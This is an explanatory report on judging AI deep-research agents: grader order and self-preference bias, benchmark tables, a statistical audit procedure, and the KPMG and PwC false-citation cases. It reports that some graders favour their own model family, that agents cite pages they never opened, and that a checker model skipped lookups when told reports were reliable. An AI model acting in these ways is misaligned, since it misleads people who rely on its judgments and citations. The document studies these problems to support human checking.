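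In some benchmarks, the grader compares two reports and judges which is better. Its judgment can depend on which report comes first. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 make 6,783 comparisons twice, with the reports in opposite orders. The model reversed its choice of winner in 6.5% of them and switched between a winner and a tie in another 2.4%.

Other graders were more sensitive to report order. In a comparison on 20 questions, GPT-5.5 reversed its choice 6.3% of the time when the order was swapped, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 13.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 15.3%. In a smaller pilot, Gemini reversed itself 20 times on readability, each time picking whichever report came first. Testers can cancel out most of this bias by using both orders and averaging the results. If they always show agent A's report first, the bias will favour A on every question.

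Averaging doesn't make different graders agree. On the same 20 questions, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek ranked four agents in the same order, but Gemini ranked Meituan's LongCat first instead of third.

Wu and colleagues also compared the grading with one person's preferences within 80 pairs of reports. Their full method, which combines checklists, comparisons and some source checks, matched 69 of the 80 preferences. GPT-5.5 matched 67 when simply asked to compare the full reports, so the extra steps made little difference to the overall choice. On evidence quality, the full method matched the reviewer only 58.8% of the time, less than on any other aspect. A grader's overall preference is therefore a poor guide to which report has better evidence.

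### Which comparisons hold up

The table shows five of the nine agents in the *CompareDR* results. GPT Researcher, running on GPT-5.5, came sixth.

| Agent | Model | Total score | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-6 | 83.08 | 86.09 |
| LongCat | LongCat | 82.62 | 83.60 |
| Claude | Claude Opus 5 | 66.93 | 69.58 |
| GPT Researcher | GPT-5.5 | 58.96 | 59.11 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 51.22 | 46.11 |

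ChatGPT's 24-point lead over GPT Researcher would very probably appear again in a second test of the same versions, because it is several times larger than the typical effect of repeating runs or changing the grader. The grader, GPT-5.5, also wrote GPT Researcher's reports, and Xie and colleagues found that graders tend to favour models from their own family. But the lead doesn't show that ChatGPT's research method is better, because ChatGPT also used a newer model.

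ChatGPT's lead of 0.46 points over LongCat is too small to rely on. In an earlier set of reports that Wu and colleagues used for other experiments, LongCat scored only 68.77, while the other six agents scored less than two points from their final results. LongCat's reports evidently changed between the two sets, so a buyer needs to know which version was scored. Several members of the *CompareDR* team also helped build LongCat, another reason to want an independent test.

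A statistically significant result can also be unreliable. In *DR3-Eval*, Claude Sonnet 4 led GLM-4.7 by 0.6 to 1.5 points, depending on the size of the collection, and Xie and colleagues report that the difference is significant. But the models' scores varied so much between runs that, even if a lead of that size is real, a single new run of each model would reverse it 10% to 31% of the time. When the team compared three graders, all of them ranked GLM-4.7 first.

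As with citation scores, total scores from different graders should never be ranked together. In the *RubricAtlas* results, Kimi K3's 50.5 points from DeepSeek ranked eighth of ten, while Claude Opus 5.5's 50.6 points from GPT-6-luna ranked first.

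## Auditing a report before relying on it

Benchmark scores describe an agent's average over many questions, so they can't tell a reader whether one particular report is right. Suppose a council is deciding whether to copy another city's driving charge. An official has a research agent's report containing 80 claims, and one afternoon to check it. A sensible audit has five steps:

1. Mark the decisive claims, meaning those that could change the council's decision if they were false. The fall in nitrogen dioxide is probably decisive, but the month the charge began isn't. Claims without citations can be decisive too.
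2. Check every decisive claim at its source. If the cited page repeats someone else's finding, follow it back to the original.
3. Number the remaining claims, draw some with a random number generator and check those in the same way. Choosing by eye favours claims that look odd or are easy to check.
4. Search for what is missing, especially the best evidence against the conclusion, later corrections, and other causes such as the electric buses.
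5. Run the question again in a new session, with neutral wording. Compare the conclusions first, then the findings behind them, and the sources last.

Sources come last in the comparison because two runs can cite almost entirely different pages, which is no cause for alarm. Opposite conclusions are a cause for alarm unless the evidence changed between the runs. Matching conclusions are only mildly reassuring, since both runs may have relied on the same bad page.

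If the official has only an hour, they should drop the random sample first. It estimates the report's general quality, but the decision depends on the decisive claims and on what the report left out.

### Why every decisive claim needs a check

If each claim is right with probability p and errors are independent, the chance that n claims are all right is p^n. With p = 0.95, that chance is about 36% for 20 decisive claims and 77% for five, so it helps to mark as decisive only the claims that could change the decision.

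The best agent in the DeepResearchEval tests barely exceeded 95% accuracy, and only when unsettled statements were left out, so 95% is not a pessimistic assumption.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because several claims often come from the same page or note. If all 20 depended on a single figure, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance that all were right would be 95%. For a typical report, the true chance that every claim is right is probably between 36% and 95%.

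### What a clean random sample shows

If a share q of the claims is wrong, a random sample of n claims contains no errors with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the upper bound

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20, the bound is about 14%. If more than 14% of the claims were wrong, a sample of 20 would contain no errors less than 5% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means here. The error rate may well be much lower, but the sample is too small to show that. A single error among the 20 raises the bound to about 22%.

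Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same formula to calculate how many AI drafts someone must check before leaving later ones unchecked. Bounding the error rate at q takes about 3/q checks, none of which finds an error. For a 5% bound, this approximation gives 60, and the exact number is 59.

The formula assumes an unlimited number of claims, but this report has only 80, so a sample of 20 covers a quarter of them. If D claims are wrong, the chance that the sample misses them all is C(80 − D, 20) / C(80, 20), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. This is 6.4% for nine errors and 4.6% for ten, so a sample with no errors rules out ten or more at 95% confidence.

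| Clean checks | Upper bound in a very long report | Upper bound in a report with 80 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 19 claims (24%) |
| 20 | 14% | 9 claims (11%) |
| 36 | 8% | 4 claims (5%) |
| 59 | 5% | 2 claims (2.5%) |

If 20 of the official's 80 claims are decisive, the sample comes from the other 60. If 20 sampled claims all prove correct, there are at most six errors among those 60, at 95% confidence.

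These figures hold only if the person checking recognises every error. Even the specialists in the DeepFact experiment missed more than a quarter of the planted errors, so the real bounds are wider.

### What an automatic checker changes

If a checker catches only a share s of the errors, a clean result limits q × s, so dividing the upper bound by s gives the limit on q. The table also shows the chance that 20 decisive claims are all correct after the reader fixes the errors the checker caught, if each claim had a 95% chance of being correct at the start.

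| Errors the checker catches | All 20 decisive claims right afterwards | Upper bound after 20 clean checks | Clean checks needed for a 5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 14% | 59 |
| 80% | 82% | 17% | 74 |
| 50% | 60% | 28% | 119 |
| 25% | 47% | 56% | 239 |

The second and fourth rows are realistic. The published DeepFact results imply that the best checker caught about 80% of unsupported claims, while GPT Researcher, used as a checker, caught about a quarter.

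A program can partly make up for the errors it misses by checking all 80 claims. If it catches each error with a probability of 80%, the chance that it would miss both of two errors is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so a report in which it flags nothing probably contains at most one error. This again assumes that it misses errors independently. A program that tends to accept the claim "cut air pollution" when the source says "roadside nitrogen dioxide fell" will do so throughout the report. Any program will also flag some correct claims, which someone then has to look up.

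A checker's accuracy also depends on what the user tells it. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review AI-written briefs on company accounts, with a tool for looking up the true figures. A wrong figure appeared in 30% of the briefs. When Lijo told the model the true rate, it let no errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it usually looked nothing up, and 22.5% of the final briefs were wrong. Warning the model that the stated rate was unverified made little difference. The prompt set a price on each lookup and each error, so other checkers may react less strongly. Still, it is safer not to tell a checker that a report is reliable, and to require the supporting passage for every claim.

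### KPMG's report on agentic AI

In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on companies' use of agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. GPTZero examined the report's 45 citations in June 2026 as part of its investigation series *Chasing the Hallucinations*. GPTZero sells tools for detecting AI-written text and false citations, and its article promotes one of them, so the company gains from finding false citations. However, the Financial Times verified the findings, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*.

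GPTZero judged that five of the report's 45 citations accurately identified real sources, 28 altered the title or other details of a real source, and 12 were too vague to trace. It also assessed whether the sources supported the text, which matters more than whether their titles were right. It found that 12 supported the text, seven supported part of it and 14 didn't support it, while the 12 untraceable ones were not judged. Between 27% and 53% of the citations therefore fully supported the text, depending on those untraceable sources.

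According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*, the bank UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London also disputed KPMG's claims about them.

Checking five randomly chosen citations would probably have exposed the problem, since the chance of picking at least one of the 14 unsupportive sources is 86%. However, even twenty checks that find no errors are only weak evidence that a report is good.

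KPMG removed the report and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published. In a statement quoted in City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, the firm said it expected staff to follow its AI guidelines, "including human oversight to validate content".

GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool found the case studies and that nobody checked them. The pattern of errors makes this plausible, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

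### PwC's reports

In July 2026, a later instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* covered four reports by PwC Middle East. One of them promotes a framework called "Citizen Pulse" and presents the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia as users. None of the pages cited in the report mentions the framework. GPTZero found signs that PwC had run surveys under that name in Australia, but it found no link between them and the framework.

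The table shows how different checks would have caught errors in the two firms' reports.

| Claim | Problem | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG: a Japanese railway uses AI agents | The cited press release is from 2019 and doesn't mention AI | Opening the page |
| KPMG: AI agents at the telecoms company KPN | The "agents" in the source are people | Reading the passage, not just searching for the word |
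| KPMG: UBS uses agentic AI in compliance monitoring | UBS called this "factually incorrect" | Looking for confirmation from UBS |
| KPMG: 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority | A KPMG survey from the same month gives 71%, though the 55% may come from other research | Searching for the original survey |
| PwC: China has 13 million public charging points | The cited source gives 3.58 million | Comparing the figures |
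| PwC: a study of air quality in Riyadh | GPTZero found no trace of it in the journal | Looking up the citation |

Software that only tests whether cited works exist would have missed most of these errors. GPTZero's checker searches the web and academic databases for each cited paper, and the company says it is more than 99% accurate, according to Fortune (2026). But only four citations in the PwC reports met GPTZero's definition of an AI-generated false citation. Many of the false claims had citations to real pages that said something else.

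PwC Middle East replied that it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations" and had quality controls for its research. eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* (2026) notes that the firm didn't explain how the errors arose. One web address in the reports contained a tag showing that the link came from ChatGPT. This suggests that someone used ChatGPT to find a source, but it doesn't establish that a research agent wrote the text.

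GPTZero chose these reports because an automated search had flagged them, so they don't show how common such errors are in consulting. But the fifth step of the audit could miss errors like these. GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini repeating claims from both firms' reports, so a second run could find the same report and appear to confirm a false claim. Only tracing the claim to its origin, such as UBS itself, would reveal the error.

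### How often readers open sources

Most readers don't open the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked on a cited source in 1% of their visits to Google result pages with an AI summary. Many of those visits were presumably for trivial questions whose answers weren't worth checking.

Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, is closer to a research agent because one of its tools writes reports with citations. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) studied Asta's logs in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* and found that users clicked through to a paper from 5.5% of the reports that a model rated as high quality and 3.8% of those it rated as low quality. Asta also shows excerpts from the papers inside the report, so some users checked claims without following a link.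 Users opened these excerpts 27% more often by their fourth query than on their first, which suggests that people learn to check.

Even when people are explicitly asked to judge accuracy, they seldom check references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 12% for clicking on references and 22% for hovering over them. Satisfaction was still high, mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but the result is closer to the logs than to what people report about themselves. In a UK survey by Ipsos, one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links, according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*.

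Most of the agents that Singha Roy and colleagues tested opened fewer than half of the pages they cited, so a reader who follows a link may be checking a page that the agent never opened.

### What checking costs

Checking can use up much of the time AI saves. Lijo reanalysed figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. If an expert reviews every draft, the maximum speedup is 404 / (4.5 + 109), or about 3.6 times. If the expert also redoes every draft that isn't better than their own work, the speedup falls to 1.12 times. These tasks aren't all research reports, and newer models presumably need fewer corrections, but their drafts still need to be reviewed.

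Smaller studies found similar demands on experts' time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI drafts for 24 cases about as good as their own writing, but reported no significant time savings because they still had to verify everything. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), 13 climate scientists spent about 46.5 hours in total turning AI drafts into a finished assessment. The final version had 67 references, up from 26 in an AI-generated draft, so much of their work was adding what the draft lacked.

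A report's length is a poor guide to how long it will take to audit. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that the time depends on how new the claims are, what evidence is available, how much the reader knows and what is at stake. Confirming a traffic figure may take two minutes, but deciding whether a road charge caused traffic to fall could take days.

Lijo decides whether skipping checks is worthwhile by dividing the time saved by the increase in errors. In one experiment, consultants worked on a task chosen to be too hard for GPT-4. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. Using AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 0.245 errors, so it was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. A council that adopts the wrong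 policy will lose far more time than that, so it should be willing to spend the whole afternoon on the audit. Five random checks may be enough for someone who only wants background on driving charges.
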